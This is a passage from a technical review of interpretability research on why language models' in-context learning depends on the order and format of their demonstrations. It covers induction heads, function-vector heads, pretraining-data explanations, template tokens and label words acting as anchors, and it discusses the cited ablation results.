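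$$\alpha_{\text{foo}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta}},\qquad \alpha_{\text{bar}}=\frac{e^{\delta}}{1+e^{\delta}} .$$

For $\delta=0.5$, the attention weights are 0.38 and 0.62. If full attention to a label would raise its logit by 4 nats, the head moves the margin about 1 nat toward "bar". Swapping the demonstrations moves it about 1 nat toward "foo" instead, so reordering changes the margin by about 2 nats, whatever the query. A negative $\delta$ would favour the first label.

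Repeated labels receive more total attention. With the labels "foo", "foo", "bar" and no positional preference, "foo" gets two thirds of the attention, which is a majority-label bias. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) describes a similar effect in model outputs, where the link between two tokens grows stronger each time they occur together in the prompt, even when the link is spurious.

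The two biases can also compete, as in the prompt by Zhao and colleagues where one final Negative demonstration outweighed three Positive ones. Suppose each demonstration gets $r$ times as much attention as the one before it. The last label then outweighs the first three together when $r^3>1+r+r^2$, which holds for $r$ above 1.84, or a score advantage of about 0.61 per demonstration. A moderate positional preference would therefore be enough. This follows from the mechanism, not from measurements of GPT-3's heads.

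### Which occurrence the model copies from

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) created the tie directly. They repeated one token several times with random tokens in between, ended the prompt on the same token, and recorded the probability each model gave to the tokens that had followed it earlier (its successors). They averaged over 5,000 prompts to remove the effect of which tokens appeared in which positions. All seven models gave the successors higher probability than other tokens, but the position of the most probable successors varied by model. They were late in the prompt for Mistral-7B and early for Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads. For Gemma-2-9B, they were in the middle when there were few repetitions and at the end when there were many.

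In 13 of 16 comparisons across the four transformers, removing the strongest induction heads lowered the average probability of the successors more than removing random heads did. Induction heads therefore carry much of the copying signal, but they do not favour the latest occurrence in every model. Such differences could help explain why Lu and colleagues found that good orders did not transfer between models, though these tests used random tokens, which are very different from labelled demonstrations.

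Induction heads do not account for all recency. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one from the middle. Ablating the 100 heads with the highest induction scores cut the probability of that word's successor from about 7% to 0.2% in the base version of Gemma-2-9B. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) also found that ablating about 5% of heads eliminated the preference for a repeated token's neighbours. But in Bajaj and colleagues' experiments, the preference for words near the end of the list commonly grew after the ablation. It also grew when they removed random heads, so part of the increase may come from general damage to the network. Still, if induction heads were the only source of recency, removing them should have weakened it.

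Positional preference matters less when the surrounding text favours one occurrence. In a second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues put a different cue word before each occurrence of the repeated token and ended the prompt with one of the cues followed by the repeated token. Most models then gave the highest probability to the successor from that cue's earlier occurrence, with smaller peaks for the other successors.

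In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found induction heads that use context to distinguish between different successors of the same token. One of their prompts describes visits to San Antonio, with its Alamo, and to San Francisco, then mentions the Alamo again and breaks off after "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in an early layer attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in a much later layer attended more to "Antonio". Saanum and colleagues also ablated a previous-token head just below another induction head and tested the model on random sequences. The induction head still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it hardly distinguished those in the right context from the others. The previous-token head had evidently supplied information about more than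 one preceding token.

Context has the same influence in ordinary prose. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured Mistral-7B's attention on novels. Across all heads, a token received 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance if it followed a one-token match, and 3.8 times if it followed a two-token match. Oskin also compared 16 copying heads with a rule that chooses the earlier occurrence whose preceding words match best. When the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the heads had copied from the latest occurrence only 35–40% of the time. They had typically chosen an occurrence from the same scene or about the same person or thing. This is evidence against a simple rule of copying the latest occurrence, although Oskin ablated no heads and deliberately selected cases where word matching is a poor guide.

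In the film example, matching longer token sequences doesn't help, because "cast ->" matches neither "film ->" nor "plot ->". To favor "foo", a head would have to match the sentence's class instead of its tokens. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies such heads with prompts in the same arrow format.

### What happens when the separator changes

The circuit also makes a prediction about format. Suppose the second demonstration uses a different arrow:

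```
good film -> foo; dull plot => bar; lovely cast ->
```

Only "foo" now follows the same arrow as the final one, so the induction head attends to "foo" and attends little to "bar". The difference in punctuation therefore determines which label the head promotes. If the final separator matched neither demonstration, the head would have nothing to copy and would put most of its attention on the attention sink.

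Matching is harder in real templates. In the "Input: … Sentiment: …" prompts of Zhao and colleagues, a colon comes before every review and every label, so a head that matches only the colon would copy the first words of reviews as readily as labels. Matching "Sentiment:" would solve this if every demonstration uses that word.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. They replaced field names such as "Article" and "Answer" with random strings but kept the colons and line breaks. In one condition, the same two strings appeared in every demonstration and the query. In the other, the strings changed each time. The last token before the label was a colon in both conditions, so one-token matching remained possible, but only the first condition allowed a longer match that would single out the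 labels.

| Model | Same random strings throughout | Different strings each time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama 7B | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama 13B | 49.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 33B | 68.2% | 64.2% |

Accuracy, averaged over six classification datasets with four demonstrations each, fell in all four models. This fits the prediction, but Bai and colleagues did not examine induction heads, and changing field names may also make it harder for a model to recognise that it should give a label. Llama 7B reached 74.8% with the original field names, so losing meaningful words reduced its accuracy far more than losing repetition did.

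*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined induction heads in Llama-2-7B using sentences that repeat a list from an earlier sentence. The heads responded most strongly to item order when the repeated list had the same surface form as the original.

However, the circuit does not explain most of the format sensitivity that Sclar and colleagues measured. They changed the layout of the whole prompt at once, so the query still matched the demonstrations. Replacing every "->" with "=>" preserves the induction match, so it should make little difference to a head that works only by matching. A new separator can matter if it also occurs elsewhere in the prompt, as the colon does. In the task where dropping two colons helped so much, doing so may have made the final token a more reliable cue for the labels. But a failed match should lower accuracy toward chance, and accuracy with the colons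 was far below chance.

### Evidence that induction heads support in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, not as accuracy on few-shot prompts. This difference shows how much the model gains from the extra context. They tracked it through the training of 34 transformers of various sizes. It rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats when the models had seen between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-head circuit, showed no abrupt rise and formed no induction heads.

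The change made some predictions worse. The opening of a Harry Potter novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models became worse at predicting this first "Potter" during the same period, as one would expect if they had started to copy the word that followed "Mrs" earlier.

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could do the work of two. They replaced each key vector with a mixture of the current and the previous one,

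$$k'_j=\sigma(a)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(a)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $a$ is a learned number for each head and $\sigma(a)$ lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the measured in-context learning. This is strong causal evidence for those models. For small models with MLPs, it supports a contribution from induction heads but only suggests that they supply most of the effect.

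Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their largest models, so the evidence there is mainly the timing and examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head also matched words across languages. Another was tested on lines of text that each followed one of four patterns, such as a month and an animal, and ended with that pattern's number. It put about 65% of its attention on the earlier numbers for the correct pattern. These examples show that a head that copies random tokens can also match categories, but they don't show how much the model relies on that head.

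Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, showed in theory and in a one-layer network why the previous-token half of the circuit can appear suddenly. With softmax attention, the best solution jumps from uniform attention to copying as the training data grows. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguished between heads that copy the next token and heads that copy whole words. The word-copying heads attend to the end of the next word, even when it consists of several tokens.

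Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in larger models given few-shot prompts. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores, about ten heads, reduced accuracy to 59.7%, and ablating 3% reduced it to 51.5%, about chance. When the same numbers of heads were chosen at random from the same layers, accuracy fell only to 85.9% and 79.7%, respectively.

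They then left the heads in place but stopped tokens from attending to whatever had followed similar tokens earlier. In the letter tasks, this meant that the final colon could not attend to the labels after earlier colons. Accuracy fell to 65.3% when they blocked this attention in 1% of heads and to 58.7% when they blocked it in 3%. Most of the accuracy lost by removing the heads thus came from losing this attention pattern. Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. On Subj, ablating 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the accuracy that the demonstrations had added, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2, the ablated model did worse with ten demonstrations than with none.

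### Function-vector heads

Other attention heads may contribute more to few-shot learning than induction heads do. In 2023 two groups independently found that a model's activations on a few-shot prompt contain a compact representation of the task, now usually called a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt without useful demonstrations can make the model perform the task. The heads that produce the vector are called function-vector heads.

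Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head $a$ on a task $t$, they first averaged its output over many prompts for that task, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}$. They then took a prompt $\tilde p$ whose demonstration labels they had shuffled, replaced the head's output with the average, and measured the change in the model's output $f$ for the correct answer $y$:

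$$S_{\text{FV}}(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

A high score means that the head's average output conveys the task to the model. Because the average is taken over many different prompts, the score does not measure whether the head's output on a single prompt depends on the order of the demonstrations.

The sets of induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But heads that ranked high on one score also tended to rank fairly high on the other, usually around the 90th to 95th percentile. Ablating induction heads could therefore damage the function-vector mechanism as well.

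Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by ablating each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. They tested accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, but ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of heads mattered about equally.

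Olsson and colleagues, however, had measured how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, that improvement depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. The two studies are compatible, because induction heads can help a model predict repeated text without being the main reason it succeeds at few-shot tasks.

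In copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether the changing heads combine induction with something else, but this does not easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores are so important.

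### How much copying still explains

Yin and Steinhardt's results weaken the conclusion that Crosbie and Shutova drew from their ablations, which did not spare function-vector heads. Blocking the attention pattern does not fully rule out a role for function-vector heads, because they may also collect their information from the labels. But the two studies also used different tasks. Crosbie and Shutova's labels "Foo" and "Bar" are always in the prompt, so a model can copy them. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that is not in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo".

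Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the role of copying by training two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the loss any token that completed a two-token sequence seen earlier in the text, which was 31.7% of tokens. Training therefore rewarded induction much less in this model. At the end of training, its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

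The model still learned tasks that require new answers. Over 34 such tasks with five demonstrations each, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. It also developed function-vector heads, so strong copying does not seem necessary for them to form, though it still had some weak induction heads.

Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears in the demonstrations by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such demonstrations, the ordinary model's average fell to 15.1%, while the average of the model with less copying rose to 22.1%. The contrast was greatest in three tasks that use whole sentences, where the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7% and the model with less copying rose from 9.4% to 18.1%. The ordinary model apparently got much of its accuracy on these tasks by repeating labels from the prompt. In the classification prompts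 where researchers measure order sensitivity, both the right and the wrong labels are usually available to copy, so copying can produce either a right or a wrong answer.

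## Pretraining text as an explanation of format sensitivity (2022–2026)

Copying by induction heads does not explain most format sensitivity. Another proposed explanation is that a model trained to predict documents learns to use layout as a clue to the kind of document. Field names, colons and line breaks help distinguish a quiz from a forum thread or a data table from an essay, and these documents continue in different ways. Two layouts with the same content could therefore produce different answers.

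### Layout as evidence about the document

The Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues offers a precise way to state this hypothesis. Let $c$ be the content of the prompt, $f$ its layout and $d$ a type of document. Then

$$p(y\mid c,f)=\sum_d p(y\mid c,f,d)\,p(d\mid c,f),\qquad p(d\mid c,f)\propto p(d)\,p(c\mid d)\,p(f\mid c,d).$$

The last factor gives more weight to the document types in which the layout is common.

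Suppose the content of a prompt leaves two types of document equally likely. One is a list of reviews with verdicts, where the next word is "Positive" with probability 0.8. The other is a form whose last field usually reads "Negative" regardless of what precedes it, so the probability of "Positive" is 0.2. If the prompt's layout is three times as common in review lists as in such forms, the two types get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and "Positive" gets a probability of 0.65. If the layout is three times as common in the forms, "Positive" gets 0.35. The log-odds of "Positive" over "Negative" move from 0.62 to −0.62 nats and the answer flips, although the review and the demonstrations are the same.

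This mechanism could push accuracy below chance. If a layout makes the model give every query the same label, and that label is rare in the test set, nearly all the answers are wrong. This could be one reason two colons held accuracy down to 4.3% on the four-way task.

In the formula, a layout's effect depends on how much more common it is in one type of document than in another. The document-type hypothesis therefore doesn't imply the simpler claim that layouts work better the more often they occur in the training text, since a very common layout may be common in the wrong documents.

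The hypothesis implies that format should matter less as demonstrations accumulate. Each new demonstration adds evidence about the task, but the layout gives most of its evidence about the document type the first time it appears. Most documents keep to one layout, so its repetition is expected whatever the document type and adds little evidence.

### Perplexity as a stand-in for familiarity

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested the simpler claim on the wording of instructions. They proposed that a prompt works better the more often it, or something like it, occurs in the training data. Exact matches turned out to be too rare to count. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, occurred word for word in the training data of Meta's OPT models. They therefore used perplexity, which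 measures how poorly a model predicts a text $o_1,\dots,o_T$:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})\Bigr).$$

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely options. Familiar text should have low perplexity.

Gonen and colleagues started with a few handwritten instructions per task and paraphrased them with GPT-3 and by translating them into other languages and back. This gave 94 to 178 prompts per task, none of which contained demonstrations. They computed the perplexity of each prompt together with the input but without the label, averaged over 1,000 inputs. The rank correlations below are between perplexity and accuracy for the two largest models, OPT (175 billion parameters) and the multilingual Bloom (176 billion). A negative number means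 that more predictable prompts did better.

| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.81 | −0.44 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Emotion (emotions in text) | −0.32 | −0.55 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.18 | −0.51 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +0.20 | −0.14 |
| Tweet Offensive (offensive tweets) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

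The relationship is strong for AG News, but in OPT it is absent or reversed for three of the other tasks. It is more consistent for single-word translation. Across nine target languages, OPT's rank correlation between perplexity and the log-probability of the correct word was between −0.57 and −0.62. The prompts differed only in the name of the language, however, so these nine results are far from independent.

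Some of the translation prompts put quotation marks around the words, as in `The word for "dog" in French is "`, and these had both lower perplexity and better scores. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlation shrank to between −0.28 and −0.38, so the quotation marks account for part of the overall correlation. An open quotation mark at the end probably helps because it rules out many continuations that aren't a single French word. The benefit would then come from the text that the layout makes likely next, as the document-type hypothesis requires, rather than from familiarity.

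A correlation with perplexity is weaker evidence than a link to counted training data. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the wording well, but simple grammar or repeated words can make a sentence predictable even if the model has never seen it. Perplexity also comes from the same model whose accuracy it is meant to explain, so both could depend on a third factor, such as how well the model represents a certain word. The paraphrases also differ in meaning. OPT's accuracy on AG News was 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?", which asks for a label more directly.

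The perplexity of a whole few-shot prompt would be an even weaker measure of its layout, because any separator becomes predictable after one or two demonstrations and most of the remaining surprisal comes from the content. A per-token measure would be more useful. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal tokens and computes how much of the difference in perplexity falls on those tokens. The same calculation could separate the surprisal of a colon from that of the words around it.

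On average, the two large models, OPT and Bloom, shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate prompts. Random choice would give an overlap of about one or less, so there was still some overlap beyond chance in which prompts worked best. But a prompt with low perplexity in both models may work well in only one of them.

### Evidence from the training data

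In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on addition and multiplication. Its 800-gigabyte training corpus, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number below 100 in their test occurs there and compare that count with the model's accuracy on problems that begin with the number. With two demonstrations, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points.

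Frequency may not be the whole cause of these gaps, because round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply. But the model did more than 20 points better on multiplications of 24 than on those of 23, a number of nearly equal size, and the gap widened to 89.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number occurred near the correct answer. The model seems to have relied heavily on memorized pairs of numbers.

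All of these prompts had the same "Q: … A:" layout, so the counts concern content. In an experiment closer to a change of form, they replaced "plus" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the demonstrations. Accuracy with two demonstrations fell from 88.2% to 7.8%, and with 16 it reached only 26.2%. The word "plus" was far more effective at prompting addition than the worked examples were. But replacing it with "#" also removes information from the query, which changing a separator does not.

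In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched 2.5 million passages from OPT's training data for text that supports in-context learning. For each passage they computed a gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the weights of the 6.7-billion-parameter model. They selected the passages whose gradients were closest in direction to the gradient for a few-shot task, then trained the model briefly on at most 2,000 of them. Accuracy at recognising spam text messages reached 64.7%, against 46.6% after the same amount of training on random passages. For four of the six tasks, the passages selected for a task clearly improved performance on it. Accuracy without demonstrations hardly changed, so the training had specifically improved the model's use of examples.

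The passages that helped with film reviews did not look like film reviews, contrary to what a topical version of the document-type hypothesis would predict. The selected passages were not significantly closer to the task's texts than random passages in any of the six tasks. They contained more rare tokens than random passages, and distant context helped less in predicting their next words. Han and colleagues suggest that such passages force a model to identify which parts of a long context are relevant. The training experiment shows that the passages as a whole improve in-context learning, but the link to any one of their features is a correlation, and the comparison did not isolate layout.

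Repeated layouts in pretraining text seem to matter for learning in-context learning. *Parallel structures* are phrases in the same passage that follow a common template, much as demonstrations do. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that removing them from the training data made in-context learning significantly worse in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and did more harm than removing repeated word sequences or long-range dependencies. This is causal evidence that models learn how to use a series of examples by training on templates in ordinary text. It does not explain why one template gives better answers than another.

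Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) controlled the training data completely in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed either by memorising the labels in its weights or by looking them up in the sequence. The researchers then tested each model on new characters with arbitrary labels to see whether it had learned to look labels up.

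Models learned in context when the training data were bursty, meaning that the character to be labelled had often appeared several times in the same sequence, and when there were many rare kinds of character. Increasing the number of kinds from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. The two abilities coexisted best when a few kinds were common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions that words have in natural languages.

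Chan and colleagues showed that the training data determine how much a transformer relies on its context. A language model can use both the labels in the prompt and associations stored in its weights, and the prompt's layout might affect which it relies on more. Chan and colleagues could not test this because all their sequences had the same layout.

### Models with the same training data prefer different formats

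Meta trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same data, but the two models often rank prompt formats differently. When Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats, the format that was worse in the smaller model was also worse in the larger one only 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was almost as high, at 55.9%, between the smaller Llama 2 and Falcon-7B, which had different training data. If a format's frequency in the training text decided how well it worked, two models trained on the same text should rank formats alike.

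Sampling error must account for some of the disagreement, since many formats differ by only a point or two. But the 57.5% figure is still hard to reconcile with the claim that frequency is the main cause. It also counts against the ideal form of the document-type hypothesis, in which models learn the distribution of their training text perfectly. Two such models would assign the same document types to every prompt and give the same answers.

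A weaker version of this explanation is still plausible, in which each model has learned its own rough associations between layouts and kinds of text. This version fits the data better but predicts less. Testing it would require finding out what kind of document a given model associates with a layout before measuring accuracy, for example by letting the model continue the layout without the task's content. Otherwise, almost any ranking of formats would be compatible with it.

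The evidence doesn't support the prediction about the number of demonstrations either. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a quarter of the tasks had a gap of at least 29.2 points between the best and worst formats with one demonstration, and a quarter had a gap of at least 31.0 points with five. Five examples may be too few to outweigh a strong association, but the ideal account implies at least some decline.

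Other results from Sclar and colleagues fit the hypothesis better. They tested the smallest Llama 2 model on 31 tasks, with 500 formats per task, to see whether any single feature affected accuracy consistently, regardless of the rest of the format. They counted two versions of a feature as clearly different if the middle halves of their accuracy results did not overlap. At least two separators between field name and text differed by this measure in 43% of tasks, compared with 45% for the numbering style of options (such as letters or Roman numerals) and 3% for the casing of field names. Separators and numbering are plausibly better clues to the kind of document than casing is. Casing could still change accuracy a great deal, but the direction of the change depended on the other features.

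Poor formats also often led to answers that were not valid labels. When Sclar and colleagues let models write freely after one demonstration, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid answers was 0.70 for the smallest Llama 2 and 0.94 for Falcon-7B. This fits the idea that some layouts made the model continue a different kind of text. But part of the correlation is automatic, because every correct answer is valid. Format still mattered when the scoring considered only valid labels, so invalid answers can't fully explain the sensitivity.

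### What the template tokens store

A layout can affect the answer only by changing the vectors inside the network. Bai and colleagues tested which of these vectors the model uses to label the query. They divided the demonstrations into template tokens (field names, colons and line breaks), stopwords (punctuation and words such as "the" and "of") and content words. After the model had processed the whole prompt, they blocked the query's tokens from attending to one of these groups. The label words always stayed visible, so the experiment measures what the other tokens add to them.

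Average accuracy on six classification datasets, with four demonstrations, was as follows:

| Hidden from the query | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.8% | 70.4% | 81.6% |
| Content words | 72.8% | 70.6% | 80.1% |
| Template tokens, including line breaks | 37.2% | 38.9% | 48.9% |
| Template tokens, except line breaks | 62.0% | 52.5% | 72.4% |

Hiding the template tokens removed a third or more of the accuracy, while hiding the far more numerous content words made almost no difference. Much of the loss came from hiding the line breaks, which carry no meaning by themselves but mark where one part of a demonstration ends.

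The contrast between template tokens and content words remained when the query could attend to the same number of each. With the label words and 20 template tokens visible, Mistral-7B reached 77.7%, compared with 62.9% for the label words and 20 content words. Twenty tokens picked at random from the whole prompt gave 69.6%.

The content still matters, but indirectly. Bai and colleagues also deleted the content words before the model read the prompt, so that no other token could incorporate information from them. Llama 7B scored 54.9% with the content deleted and 72.8% with it only hidden from the query, while Llama 33B scored 70.4% and 80.1%. The tokens still visible to the query must have incorporated information about the content while the model was processing the demonstrations.

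A new separator can change the answer in two ways. First, the separator token helps form the query vector at its position, and so helps determine what an attention head collects there. Suppose "subpar" contributes −1 along a sentiment direction and "acting" contributes 0. If a head at a colon gives the two words scores of 2 and 0, 88% of its attention goes to "subpar" and it stores −0.88. At a dash, the same head might score both words equally and store −0.5. Second, the separator affects the key vector at its position, which changes how strongly later tokens attend to whatever the head has stored. Both effects recur in every demonstration, and the separator also changes at the end of the query that follows them.

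A separator can store information even if it has no meaning. In prompts with one demonstration and random strings as field names, letting the query attend to those strings often raised accuracy. Bai and colleagues suggest that models learn to use such positions because similar tokens, such as web page markup or database column names, divide up much of their training text.

They tested whether the meaning of the field names matters by swapping them, so that "Answer:" introduced the article and "Article:" the label. The swapped prompts used the same words and repeated them just as consistently. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 49.8% in Llama 7B and from 81.6% to 73.2% in Llama 33B, but hardly changed in OpenLlama 3B. The document-type hypothesis seems to explain the losses, because "Article:" rarely precedes a one-word category in ordinary text.

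The SST-2 film reviews complicate this reading. The swap cut Llama 7B's accuracy from 94.3% to 11.4%. Accuracy was also 11.4% when random strings replaced the field names, though a random string, unlike "Review:", wouldn't prompt the model to write a review instead of a verdict. Llama 7B seems to have depended on the word "Sentiment" in its usual place, and failed in much the same way whatever replaced it. Llama 33B still scored 94.9% after the swap.

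These ablations show that template tokens carry information the model needs, but not that changes in this information cause the accuracy gaps between ordinary formats. Activation patching at the separators, between a prompt with colons and the same prompt with dashes, could test that more directly. Sclar and colleagues instead ran their format classifier on only the two dimensions along which the last layer's vector varied most. Where the classifier worked better, the accuracy gap between formats also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.42 for one demonstration and 0.56 for five. Since the last layer's vector determines the answer, formats that lead to different answers must differ there anyway, so the correlation is little evidence of where the difference arises.

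Dependence on template tokens also varies between models. In Gemma 3 4B (2025), average accuracy on three datasets was 81.4% with the template tokens hidden and 85.6% with the content words hidden. It was still 80.4% when only the stopwords and labels were visible. Evidently, several kinds of token carried information about the demonstrations, which might make a model less dependent on any one separator.

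### After instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on requests and suitable responses. Template tokens remained essential in the chat versions of Llama 2, even though this training could in principle teach a model to ignore layout, since the same request can come in many forms. When Bai and colleagues hid the template tokens from the query, accuracy was 31.4% for the 7-billion-parameter chat model and 38.7% for the 13-billion-parameter one, compared with 76.1% and 74.7% when they hid the content words.

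Instruction tuning did not remove the differences between formats either. Sclar and colleagues found large gaps between formats in both Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, which starts from the same pretrained weights. In 61.1% of format pairs, the same format was worse for both models, only slightly more often than for the two Llama 2 models. Tuning reversed the order in the remaining 38.9%.

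## Label words as the place where demonstrations are stored (2023–2025)

Bai and colleagues measured what the template tokens add to the label words, but not what the label words themselves hold. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that the label words are the main place where the model stores information from the demonstrations. In the shallow layers, near the input, each label word gathers the content of its demonstration through attention. The vector at "Negative" then carries information about "Subpar acting" as well as the label's own meaning. In the deep layers, the model retrieves this information from the label words at the final position, where it produces its answer. Wang and colleagues therefore call the label words anchors.

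If the hypothesis is right, reordering the demonstrations can change the answer by changing the information stored at the label words, or by changing how much attention each label word gets when the model predicts the answer.

### Measuring the flow of information

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They used the film reviews of SST-2, the news topics of AGNews, the question types of TREC and the emotions of EmoC, a set of short dialogues. Each prompt contained one demonstration per class. To estimate how much each attention link matters, they multiplied its weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight:

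$$I_l=\Bigl|\sum_h A_{h,l}\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,l}}\Bigr| .$$

$A_{h,l}$ is the matrix of attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, $L$ is the loss on the correct label, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The entry $I_l(t,s)$ is the saliency score for information moving from position $s$ to position $t$. Suppose a link has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of −3. Their product is −0.6, so removing the link would raise the loss by about 0.6 nats if the loss changed linearly with the weight. The score is a rough guide because the loss usually doesn't change linearly.

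With label words at positions $p_1,\dots,p_C$ and the final position at $T$, three averages summarise each layer:

$$S_{\text{text→label}}=\operatorname{mean}_{k,\;s<p_k} I_l(p_k,s),\qquad S_{\text{label→final}}=\operatorname{mean}_{k} I_l(T,p_k),$$

and $S_{\text{other}}$, the mean over all remaining links. On all four datasets, the flow from text to labels was strong in the shallow layers, while the flow from labels to the final position was weak. The text-to-label flow then declined with depth, and the label-to-final flow became the largest of the three. Both usually exceeded the average of the other links.

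That last comparison is a fairly weak test, because most pairs of tokens in a prompt have little to do with each other. A strong flow through a few colons or line breaks would barely change the average. The text-to-label measure also counts all the text before a label word, including earlier demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether a label gathers information only from its own demonstration.

### Do the label words matter causally?

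To test the gathering stage, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention from label words to all earlier tokens, five layers at a time. They then measured how often GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J kept their original answers. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the answers most. Blocking it in the last five layers, or isolating random non-label words instead, had almost no effect. This causal test shows that the models' answers depend on information that label words gather in the early layers.

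Some of the information that label words collect may be about what kind of answer should come next. In one AGNews example, the model's five most likely next words were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After blocking in the first five layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" was still the most likely of the four label words, so the predicted label didn't change, even though the model no longer seemed likely to produce a topic.

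The evidence for the reading stage was correlational. Wang and colleagues predicted the model's output label from the final position's attention to each label word, and scored the predictions by AUC. Here, AUC is the probability that a label word gets more attention in a random case where the model outputs that label than in a random case where it doesn't. Chance is 0.5, and the deep layers came close to 0.8. But attention could follow the decision without causing it, for instance if earlier layers had already determined the output "Positive" and the final position then attended to the matching word.

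Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, ran a causal test. They gave Mistral-7B film reviews with arbitrary labels and found a small set of heads that attended mainly to the label words. They then swapped these heads' attention between the labels of the two classes. Swapping 20 heads cut accuracy from about 100% to 11%, while swapping attention between random tokens left it at 99%. Because the task had only two labels, 11% accuracy means the model usually gave the opposite label, as expected if attention decides which label it reads. The effect was smaller in other models, with accuracy falling to 50% in Llama-3-8B, 41% in Llama-3-70B and 64% in Qwen2-72B.

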